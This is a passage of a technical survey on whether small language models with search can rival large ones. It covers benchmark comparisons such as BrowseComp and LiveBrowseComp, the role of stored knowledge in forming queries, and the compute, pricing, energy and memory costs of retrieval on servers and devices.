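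| LiteResearcher-4B | BrowseComp | 27.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 30.0% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 67.6% |
| ABSeeker-4B | BrowseComp | 55.3% | GPT-5, 54.9% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.4% |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | BrowseComp | 74.4% | GLM-5.3, 75.3% | Kimi K3, 91.2% |

These comparisons are approximate. Lu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both report 54.9% for GPT-5, the figure OpenAI published, so probably neither group ran GPT-5 in its own harness. The best large model was ahead by 40, 28 and 17 points. A small agent can match some large models on BrowseComp, often older ones, but the leading large models remain well ahead.

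Results on other tests are mixed. LiteResearcher-4B scored 71.3% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (71.2%). ABSeeker nearly tied with GPT-5 on the May 2025 edition of xbench, a test of web research, 77.0% to 77.9%. On the October edition, its score fell to 46.0%, while GPT-5 scored 75.0%. FORT-Searcher-4B did well on questions with a single hidden answer but scored only 57.9% on WideSearch, where an agent has to collect many pieces of information. Four of the five large models in that comparison scored between 78% and 82%. Deng and colleagues ran WideSearch without context management, which may particularly hurt an agent that has to keep track of many facts.

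DR-Tulu2-4B's results cover the widest range of subjects. Across ten benchmarks in general web search, science and finance, it averaged 49.3, compared with 39.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model with almost 100 times as many parameters as DR-Tulu2-4B, scored only 0.9 points higher than it. This is the best evidence so far that a small model can perform about as well as a much larger one when both can search, but only the small model had specialised training. FORT-Searcher's results suggest that such training also improves larger models a great deal.

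WATTBA gives averages over nine benchmarks with and without search, which make it possible to compare the small agent with a leading commercial model in both conditions:

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 7.9 | 48.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.3 | 65.7 | 28.4 |

The small model with search scores 11.5 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol without search. When both models can search, GPT-6.1 Sol leads by 16.9 points, compared with 29.4 points when neither can.

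## How much a model must know before it can search well

Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over DR-Tulu2-4B when both can search may come from stored knowledge, which could help a model both search and answer questions. If searching well depends heavily on stored knowledge, moving facts out of a small model's weights would be self-defeating, because the model would have to look up nearly everything and would search poorly.

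### The objection, premise by premise

A question from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, illustrates the problem. It asks for a software product with a security vulnerability and gives these clues:

- The product's name is inspired by a term to do with labour.
- An agency whose acronym is also a question word published a technical report on that term, about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America.
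- The developer is a Canadian company with a nest-building bird in its name.

The answer is WorkTime. To find it, an agent has to do four things, and each seems to require knowledge:

1. It has to form a query. "Agency" is a poor search term, so the agent needs to connect the question word with the World Health Organization (WHO).
2. It has to recognise a relevant page. A notice about a vulnerability in WorkTime may not mention health, eclipses or birds.
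3. It has to judge the source. An agent that knows how companies disclose vulnerabilities can tell an official record from an unreliable copy.
4. It has to combine facts, such as the date of the eclipse and the date of the report.

A model that lacks the background knowledge to write a good query can't always look it up, because that takes another query, which may need background knowledge too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) states that domain knowledge helps a model form effective queries. Its developers therefore aim for broad factual knowledge in the weights of their 80-billion-parameter model and use search for rare and recent facts.

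Goedecke makes a similar objection about reasoning in general. People learn techniques from concrete examples and can apply them more widely only after a lot of practice. He suspects that the examples may be "load-bearing", so that removing them from a model would remove the technique as well. He also cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while in a large one it also activated broader patterns such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such broad concepts and a small model has no room for them, looking up facts won't fix its reasoning.

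In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning about problems with checkable answers can be compressed into few parameters, while knowledge takes more parameters the more facts and concepts it covers. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. On 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 76.4, compared with 78.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. But it did worse than larger models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

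These results don't refute Goedecke's argument about examples. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an ordinary pre-trained model, and trained it on many worked solutions from stronger models. The examples may have been essential, even if what the model learned from them fits into 3 billion parameters. Competition problems also state nearly everything specific that the solver needs, so they don't test how well a model searches.

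A very small-scale experiment gives some support to Karpathy's stronger claim, that stored facts get in the way of reasoning. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,500 parameters solved all four in every attempt, while models with 5,000 to 10 million parameters never solved any. When they added 50 capital cities to the training text, no model could solve the missing problems.

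This is weak evidence about language models. With the cities added, the smallest model got fewer than 40% of all the arithmetic problems right, so it may have run out of capacity. Even the version trained on arithmetic alone had filled gaps in a small table rather than learned to add, because it got every addition problem wrong when the numbers went up to 19.

### General knowledge and particular facts

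Separating general knowledge from particular facts makes the objection easier to assess. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) defines factual knowledge as knowledge tied to a named person, place or thing, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency. General knowledge includes arithmetic, physical laws and what an election is.

The WorkTime question requires general knowledge, for example that agencies publish reports and that software can have vulnerabilities. The date of the eclipse is a particular fact, but it is easy to look up because the question contains the right search terms. The existence of the WHO is also a particular fact, but an agent that has never heard of the WHO may not know what to search for. Well-known names like the WHO are good candidates for the "basic curriculum" that Karpathy would keep in the weights. The objection is therefore strongest against a model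 with no general knowledge, which nobody is proposing, and weaker against one that lacks only obscure names, dates and figures.

Gu and colleagues measured how much particular facts help. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and turned them into 6,290 linked pages, once with the real names and once with invented ones. In the second version, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. General knowledge is equally useful in both versions, but memorised facts help only with the real names. The benefit of those facts is the difference in performance:

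$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested six models, the smallest with 20 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several pages. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely an answer's words matched the reference answer. Without any pages, the models scored about 20 when the questions used real names and almost 0 when they used invented ones. With ten pages that included all the necessary ones, they did at least as well on invented names as on real ones. Combining facts therefore doesn't seem to require prior knowledge of the people and places involved, as long as the model has the right pages.

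Particular facts helped in finding those pages. With a single search, the knowledge advantage was larger than in the closed-book setting, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the advantage was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller than closed-book, respectively, but did not disappear. The retriever found fewer of the right pages when the names were invented. It used GPT-5-mini to build its index, so part of the advantage may come from the retriever handling real names better rather than from better queries.

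In a second task, agents had to get from one page to another by following links. When they could see only the link names, real names raised their success rate by 20 to 30 points. Letting them read the pages reduced this advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent looking for the page about the Brussels metropolitan area chose Ghent because it is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. This supports the first two premises, since knowing facts about a name helps an agent guess where to look.

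### How large agents use their memory

LiveBrowseComp investigates in three ways the suspicion that agents with high BrowseComp scores were often using the web to confirm answers they already had.

Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. Search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to 69.8%. Agents with similar scores can therefore depend on search to very different degrees.

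Models may have learned some of the closed-book answers from leaked benchmark answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, cite Anthropic's finding that BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, where they can end up in training text. Leaks can also raise scores when models search. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), an agent may find the article a question was based on, or a page that gives the benchmark's answer.

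For the second test, the researchers took the BrowseComp-Plus index and removed the documents that support each answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
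| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The agents could have ignored the useless results and answered from memory, but most of their correct answers disappeared. The paper concludes that agents search mainly to confirm their guesses and often drop a correct guess if they find no support for it.

The size of the drop may have other causes too. Some of the remaining documents were included because they looked relevant, so they may have misled the agents as the distracting passages described earlier did. The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt told most of them to avoid unsupported speculation. Agents that followed the second instruction may have withheld answers they couldn't confirm.

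In the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than a search result, and the share exceeded 60% later in the runs. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds only 24.7 to 32.2% of the time.

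Starting from a guess is often a good way to search. For example, an agent that suspects the WHO is involved can look for its reports. But when the guess was wrong, the agents often just reworded the failed query or overlooked evidence that pointed elsewhere. The tracing therefore partly supports the objection, because large agents do rely on their own knowledge to decide what to search for, but it also shows that this reliance can mislead them.

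### Questions about the last 90 days

LiveBrowseComp has 335 human-written questions about recent, little-known facts. Each depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a minor film, a sports result or a software vulnerability. Reviewers checked that older pages alone were not enough to answer the questions. They also gave each question to three people and discarded it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, so the two sets are about equally hard for people.

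Closed-book, all the models scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, or 14 to 36 points less than on BrowseComp. These are the results for the seven open models, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 60.6% | 30.5% |
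| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| GLM 5.0 | 744 billion | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 60.4% | 28.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2 rose from last place to second, while MiniMax, which had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, fell to last. Memory probably explains much of this change, but perhaps not all, because the agents all used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones.

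The gap between the best and worst open models shrank from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp. This is consistent with memory explaining part of the gap, but lower scores can also narrow differences. The best score was 1.32 times the worst on BrowseComp and 1.37 times on LiveBrowseComp, so the gap did not shrink relative to the scores.

### From large models to small ones

LiveBrowseComp included no small models. The open models it tested had at least 230 billion parameters, and the rest were leading commercial models whose sizes are not public. Any conclusion about small models is therefore an inference, and the results can support opposite conclusions.

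The pessimistic inference is that small models will search worse because they have less knowledge to guess from. If large agents base more than half of their queries on their own guesses, an agent with 4 billion parameters will probably make fewer good ones. Recent questions don't remove this disadvantage, because many of their clues refer to older facts. No model could have memorised the vulnerability in WorkTime, but a large model is more likely than a small one to recognise the WHO.

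The optimistic inference is that BrowseComp understates how well small agents search, because part of a large model's score comes from memory. Memory doesn't help with facts from the past few months, so the large model's lead should shrink for users who mostly ask about those. A small model may also have fewer wrong guesses to stick to, although these tests don't measure that.

*LiveSearchBench* is a more direct test and uses small models. It has 300 questions based on changes to Wikidata in late 2021 and 300 based on changes in mid-2025. The table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5, with ordinary retrieval and after Search-R1 training.

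| Model | Retrieval, 2021 facts | Retrieval, 2025 facts | Search-R1, 2021 facts | Search-R1, 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 36.3% | 16.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| 7B | 40.3% | 22.4% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| 14B | 52.8% | 26.6% | 54.8% | 28.4% |

With Search-R1, the 14B model's lead over the 3B model fell from 16.8 points on the older facts to 7.4 on the newer ones, and the ratio of their scores fell from 1.44 to 1.35. With ordinary retrieval, the lead fell from 16.5 points to 10.5, but the ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.65. These results give the optimistic inference some support for models trained to search, but little for models that simply receive passages. The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty, and the leading models are far larger than 14B.

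Larger models can still score higher with tools when no model can remember the answer. The answers to EvoBrowseComp's questions all became available in 2026. Without tools, Qwen3.5 models with 27 to 397 billion parameters scored between 0.8% and 2.9% on the English questions, with no clear advantage for the larger ones. With tools, the 27B model scored 25.0%, the 35B and 122B models both scored 29.2%, and the 397B model scored 42.0%.

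Memory of the answers can't explain this 17-point difference. The largest model may know more about the older facts in the questions, reason better or search more efficiently. Efficiency matters because Wang and colleagues allowed only 40 tool calls per question. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went over this limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at a lower setting. A small agent trained to finish within the limit could therefore narrow the gap without knowing more facts.

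### Pre-training without names

The most direct way to test the objection is to remove particular facts from the training text and see whether the model gets worse at searching. *Knowledgeless Language Models* describes such an experiment with models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Before pre-training, a program replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model couldn't connect facts about the same entity from different texts. The program left numbers and dates in. The researchers also trained a second version of each model on the original text.

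These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary twin | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, factual statements, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, questions about a given passage | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| TriviaQA, with BM25 results | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions, with BM25 results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
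| Natural Questions, with optional search | 38.2 | 44.9 |

The model lost nearly all its factual recall but got better at reading, everyday reasoning and answering from search results. When it could choose whether to search, it searched on 56% of Natural Questions items, compared with 41% for its twin. The share of answers unsupported by the evidence fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. This is good evidence that a small model can lose most specific facts and still handle simple lookups well, at least at this scale of training.

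The comparison may overstate the ability of the model trained without names. Whenever someone uses that model, a program replaces the names in the question and passages with placeholders, then restores them in the answer. A placeholder like PERSON184 shows that the name is a person's, which the ordinary model has to work out for itself. The researchers also fine-tuned both models for each test, and even their longest pre-training runs used only 20 billion tokens, compared with trillions for the small models people normally use.

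The answers were also easier to search for than those in BrowseComp, because most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA name or clearly describe their subject, so a query can reuse their wording. For the WorkTime question, the agent has to come up with "World Health Organization" without seeing it in the question, and a model that saw almost no names in training is unlikely to do that. The experiment therefore answers the objection only for direct questions.

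Removing facts also makes it harder for a model to judge sources. The models in Setiawan's tests checked passages against their own closed-book answers, which a model that recalls almost nothing can't do.

### Using the information a search returns

The objection assumes that a small model's main problem is missing knowledge, but the model may also be worse at using knowledge it receives. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Gemma 4 models. The researchers interrupted failed attempts at mathematics and science problems and inserted one of three texts:

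- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check."
- a short piece of relevant information from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not give away the answer
- similar information about an unrelated problem.

At points from which the model never reached the right answer in repeated attempts, a prompt to reconsider helped a little, unrelated information hardly helped, and relevant information helped much more. Small models reached such points more often than large ones, especially in science. They also gained less from the relevant information, so supplying a missing fact does not fully make up for their smaller size.

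Training can reduce this weakness. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to query larger models, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, above the 41.6% of Qwen3-14B without this training. Much of the small model's difficulty seems to come from too little practice in asking for information and using it. But Qwen3-4B kept all the facts from its pre-training, and the larger models that answered its queries had far more, so the result does not establish how few facts a model needs to ask the right questions.

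## What looking up costs compared with a larger model

A small model needs less computation per token than a large one, but a lookup gives it more tokens to process. A lookup can involve several costs:

- the computation, or the price per token, for reading search results and passages
- a fee for each search, if a company runs the search engine
- waiting time
- memory for the model, the index and the text in the context window
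- upkeep of the documents and their index.

### Operations per token

As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. Processing $T$ tokens with $N_{\text{active}}$ active parameters therefore takes about

$$C \approx 2\, N_{\text{active}}\, T$$

operations. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. Many large models activate only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active for each token.

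The table shows calculations, not measurements, from applying the rule to three cases with two versions of the large model, of which the dense one is hypothetical. The calculations include 100 tokens for the question and answer in the single-passage case, assume that the agent processes each token only once, and count the question within the large model's 500 tokens.

| Case | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
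|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model reads one 1,000-token passage | 4 billion | 1,100 | 8.8 trillion |
| 4B agent reads 100,000 tokens over many searches | 4 billion | 100,000 | 800 trillion |
| Dense large model answers closed-book | 397 billion | 500 | 397 trillion |
| Partly active large model answers closed-book | 17 billion | 500 | 17 trillion |

With one passage, the small model needs 1/45 of the dense model's computation and about half of the partly active model's. The agent needs twice as much computation as the dense model and 47 times as much as the partly active one.

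The small model loses its advantage when it processes more than

$$T_{\text{small}} = T_{\text{large}} \times \frac{N_{\text{large}}}{N_{\text{small}}}$$

tokens, where each $N$ counts active parameters. That is about 50,000 tokens against the dense model but only 2,125 against the partly active one. Four 1,000-token chunks, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, already exceed the lower limit. If the large model reasons at length and uses 5,000 tokens instead of 500, both limits are ten times higher. If both models read the same documents, the small one again needs about a quarter of the partly active model's computation.

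The rule leaves out attention, the comparison of each token with the ones before it. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and an attention width of 4,096, attention adds about 590,000 operations per token for every earlier token. This doubles the computation for a token once about 13,600 tokens precede it. If the whole history stays in context, attention raises the agent's total from 800 trillion operations to about 3,750 trillion. The increase is smaller for Qwen3.5-4B, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers.

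Counting operations also treats reading and writing alike, although writing a token usually takes more energy on a server. A model can read many tokens in parallel, but it writes them one at a time and has to fetch its active weights from memory for each one. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured this on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. With ordinary software and one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B used about 155 to 220 times as much energy per output token as per input token. This favours a small model that reads a lot and writes little, though servers that handle many requests together can share each fetch of the weights among them.

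The same model took 25.5 seconds and used 7,600 joules to read 112,000 tokens with ordinary software, but took 3.5 seconds and used 1,005 joules with vLLM, a program optimised for serving models. The vLLM figures may not cover a complete reading. By the rule of thumb, reading the text needs about 1,800 trillion operations, which would take at least 5.7 seconds at the A100's rated peak speed. The prompts repeated the same text and each test followed a warm-up run, so vLLM may have reused earlier work.

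### Repeated reading and caching

An agent's harness calls the model again at every step, and each call includes the history so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Its final history has 100,000 tokens, but if the model rereads everything at each step, it processes 2.55 million tokens in total. Caching avoids this rereading by saving the model's internal state for text it has already read.

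Anthropic's *Pricing* makes it possible to estimate the savings for companies' models. Writing to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs between 2.5% and 10%, depending on the model. Leaving out the output, these are the calculated prices for the 50-step search:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.255 | $0.037 |
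| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $5.10 | $0.495 |

Caching makes both models much cheaper, but it reduces Sonnet's price by a larger proportion, from 20 times Haiku's price to 13 times. A long history can also raise an agent's price per token, since Haiku costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens.

Real agents depend heavily on caching. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of research in scanned financial records, GPT-6.1 Sol read 2.69 million cached tokens per attempt and only about 4,000 at the normal input price. Each attempt cost $0.62, but would have cost about $5.67 at the listed prices without caching. According to *VeriTrace* (2026), caching would cut its research agent's cost per question from $1.96 to between $0.70 and $1.20.

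Shorter contexts also save money. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) compared ways of using GPT-4.1 and o3 to find scientific papers. Agents that carried a growing history through 14 to 20 tool calls cost about eight times as much as one that made few searches and scored each paper in a separate short call.

### Search fees

For simple questions, the search fee can be much larger than the cost of the tokens in the results. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls, plus the price of those tokens, and Anthropic has charged the same. Independent services cost less. Keenable's *Serper sells Google SERPs at $1 per 1,000* (2026) gives $5 to $7.50 per 1,000 for search services designed for AI, and CostBench's *All Brave Search API Plans & Pricing* gives $4 to $5 for Brave.

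At Anthropic's prices, Haiku 5.5 can read a 1,000-token passage and write a short answer for about $0.00013. A closed-book answer from Sonnet 5.5, with 100 tokens of input and 400 of output, costs $0.0042. Haiku is about 32 times cheaper if the passage comes from a free local index. If it needs one search at $0.005, it costs slightly more than Sonnet's closed-book answer, but about a quarter of the $0.021 that Claude Fable 5.1 would cost. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, so they can be compared here only by price.

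### Prices of complete research tasks

Chen and colleagues compared DR-Tulu2-4B with nine other open models by average accuracy on ten benchmarks and API price per question. All ten models cost at most about $0.25 per question, and none of the others was both cheaper and more accurate than DR-Tulu2-4B. Its accuracy was within a point of Qwen3.5-397B's, so a small agent can be good value even if it makes many searches.

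*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that the first DR Tulu, with 8 billion parameters, was much cheaper on health questions than a commercial research agent, at $0.0030 per question compared with more than $2.20 for Perplexity's sonar-deep-research. But DR Tulu mostly searched a collection of scientific papers, and its search fees were only $0.0002 per question. If each of its 5.7 searches per question had cost $0.005, the fees alone would have been about $0.028, more than nine times the reported total.

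Large models can also be cheap research agents. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote reports from the local Wikipedia copy for $0.0125 each in model calls, compared with $2.13 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. Much of the price difference between research agents therefore comes from the provider and method, not just model size.

The total number of parameters is also a poor guide to price because some models use only a fraction of them at a time. Tongyi DeepResearch has 30 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion at a time, according to IBM's *Deep research on a dime*. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of writing medical guidelines, it cost about $0.02 and took 116 seconds per task. GPT-4.1 with search cost $0.03 and took 39 seconds, not counting search fees.

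Some small agents also depend on a large model to read web pages. In *Seer* (2026), agents as small as 4 billion parameters use Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to extract relevant evidence. By the rule of thumb, this larger model uses more than four times as much computation to read each token as a 4B model would.

### Waiting time and energy on personal devices

A small model on a laptop can answer from a few passages in seconds if it processes them on the right hardware. In *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, Cheng and Lai (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on a laptop with 120 questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared the laptop's general-purpose processor (CPU), built-in graphics processor (GPU) and neural processing unit (NPU), which is designed for AI calculations.

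| Processor | Reading speed | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 787 tokens/s | 9.5 s | 315 J |
| CPU | 43 tokens/s | 38.0 s | 1,251 J |
| GPU | 25 tokens/s | 63.6 s | 2,051 J |

The laptop drew about 33 watts in every case, so energy use depended almost entirely on running time. The measured speeds and waiting times imply inputs of about 1,000 tokens, similar to the single-passage case above. Even on the CPU, at an assumed $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.0001 per question, a fiftieth of the price of a $0.005 search. Battery life matters more than the electricity bill. A 55-watt-hour battery would last for about 630 questions on the NPU or 160 on the CPU.

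In a long search, reading alone can be too slow. At these speeds, reading 100,000 tokens would take 38 minutes on the CPU and about two minutes on the NPU, even without the slowdown that long contexts cause. The NPU version also had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, so an agent would have to read the text in pieces.

Long prompts also delay answers on phones. In *MedPsy* (2026), a 1.7B medical model on a OnePlus 13's CPU took 13 seconds to start answering a 551-token prompt and 94 seconds to start answering a 4,134-token one. *SmartRAG* (2026) tested a complete retrieval system on two phones and found a 1.7B model usable but a 4B model too slow for interactive use. *Pocket RAG* reduced the wait for the first token on a Samsung phone from 14.2 to 3.7 seconds through software changes that processed the prompt in batches, compressed the cache and selected less text.

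Measurements of phone NPUs conflict. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that NPUs could read more than 1,400 tokens per second, while CPUs were usually faster at writing. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) found the reverse. Differences in software may explain the conflict, because Cai and colleagues measured a reading speed of 1,464 tokens per second with the chip maker's program and 115 with llama.cpp, a popular open-source one.

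Energy use on phones can also differ from the pattern on servers. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, found that input tokens took three to six times as much energy as output tokens on three small models, but output tokens took more on Gemma 2 2B. Part of the energy is fixed for each prompt, so the energy per input token should fall for longer texts. Heat can also limit repeated lookups. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EnerInfer*, give 42°C as an example limit for the back of a phone, and several requests in a row can bring it close to that temperature.

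A phone can also run a larger model. *Millie 2* (2026) runs a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at almost 14 tokens per second for the first 512 tokens, so a 500-token closed-book answer would take about 36 seconds. The model processes input slowly. After a saved text of about 990,000 tokens, it processed new text at 61 tokens per second, although it would probably be faster with a shorter context.

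### Memory for weights and context

A model that uses only some of its parameters at a time saves computation, but it still has to store all of them. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-397B takes up about 200 GB. A 4B model takes up 2 to 3 GB, which fits on a laptop or a good phone.

The saved state of a long context can take more memory than a small model's weights. At 16 bits per number, Qwen3-4B stores about 147 kilobytes for each token, or 14.7 GB for 100,000 tokens. Short contexts need much less memory. The 4B model in *MedPsy* used at most 4.83 GB on a laptop with 8,000 tokens of context. The index takes additional memory.

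### One-time and recurring costs

Training, indexing and updating cost money regardless of how many questions people ask. If these fixed costs come to $F$ over a period with $Q$ questions, and each question costs $c$ to answer, the full cost per question is

$$\frac{F}{Q} + c$$

A developer pays for training once, and users of a published model pay none of that cost. For example, the search fees for training DR-Tulu2-4B do not change the price of answering a later question.

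Indexing is also cheap when many questions share the cost. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports that turning 21 million tokens of code into vectors cost less than $1. At that rate, indexing a Wikipedia collection of 3 billion tokens would cost up to $143, about the same as 28,600 searches at $0.005 each. A company with many users would soon recover that cost, but one person might not. Indexing can also run locally, and on the laptop that Cheng and Lai tested, ten company reports with about 2 million tokens took 12 minutes on the NPU and 94 minutes on the CPU.

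Keeping the index current adds a recurring cost that depends mainly on how many documents change. When only a few facts change, updating the index is much cheaper than updating the weights. Developers can also pay for a hosted index. OpenAI lists storage at $0.10 per gigabyte per day, with the first gigabyte free, and searches at $2.50 per 1,000.

### Privacy and offline use

Price matters little if questions must not leave the device or there is no reliable connection. Either condition rules out both a large model on a company's server and live search.

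*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where connections are intermittent and mobile data is expensive. It runs entirely on an Android device, with a 4B model and 63,650 passages from medical guidelines. On a high-end tablet, a typical answer took about 43 seconds on the CPU or 19 on the GPU. The system needs at least 6 GB of memory and about 4.5 GB of free storage, of which the passages and their index take only 275 MB.

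Lookup is worthwhile only if its benefits justify the wait. Ren found that retrieved passages did not improve the 4B model's answers on average, although they helped when they contained the specific guidance a question needed. The passages also let a nurse check the answer against the cited guideline offline. The system is a research prototype that Ren has not tested in clinical use.
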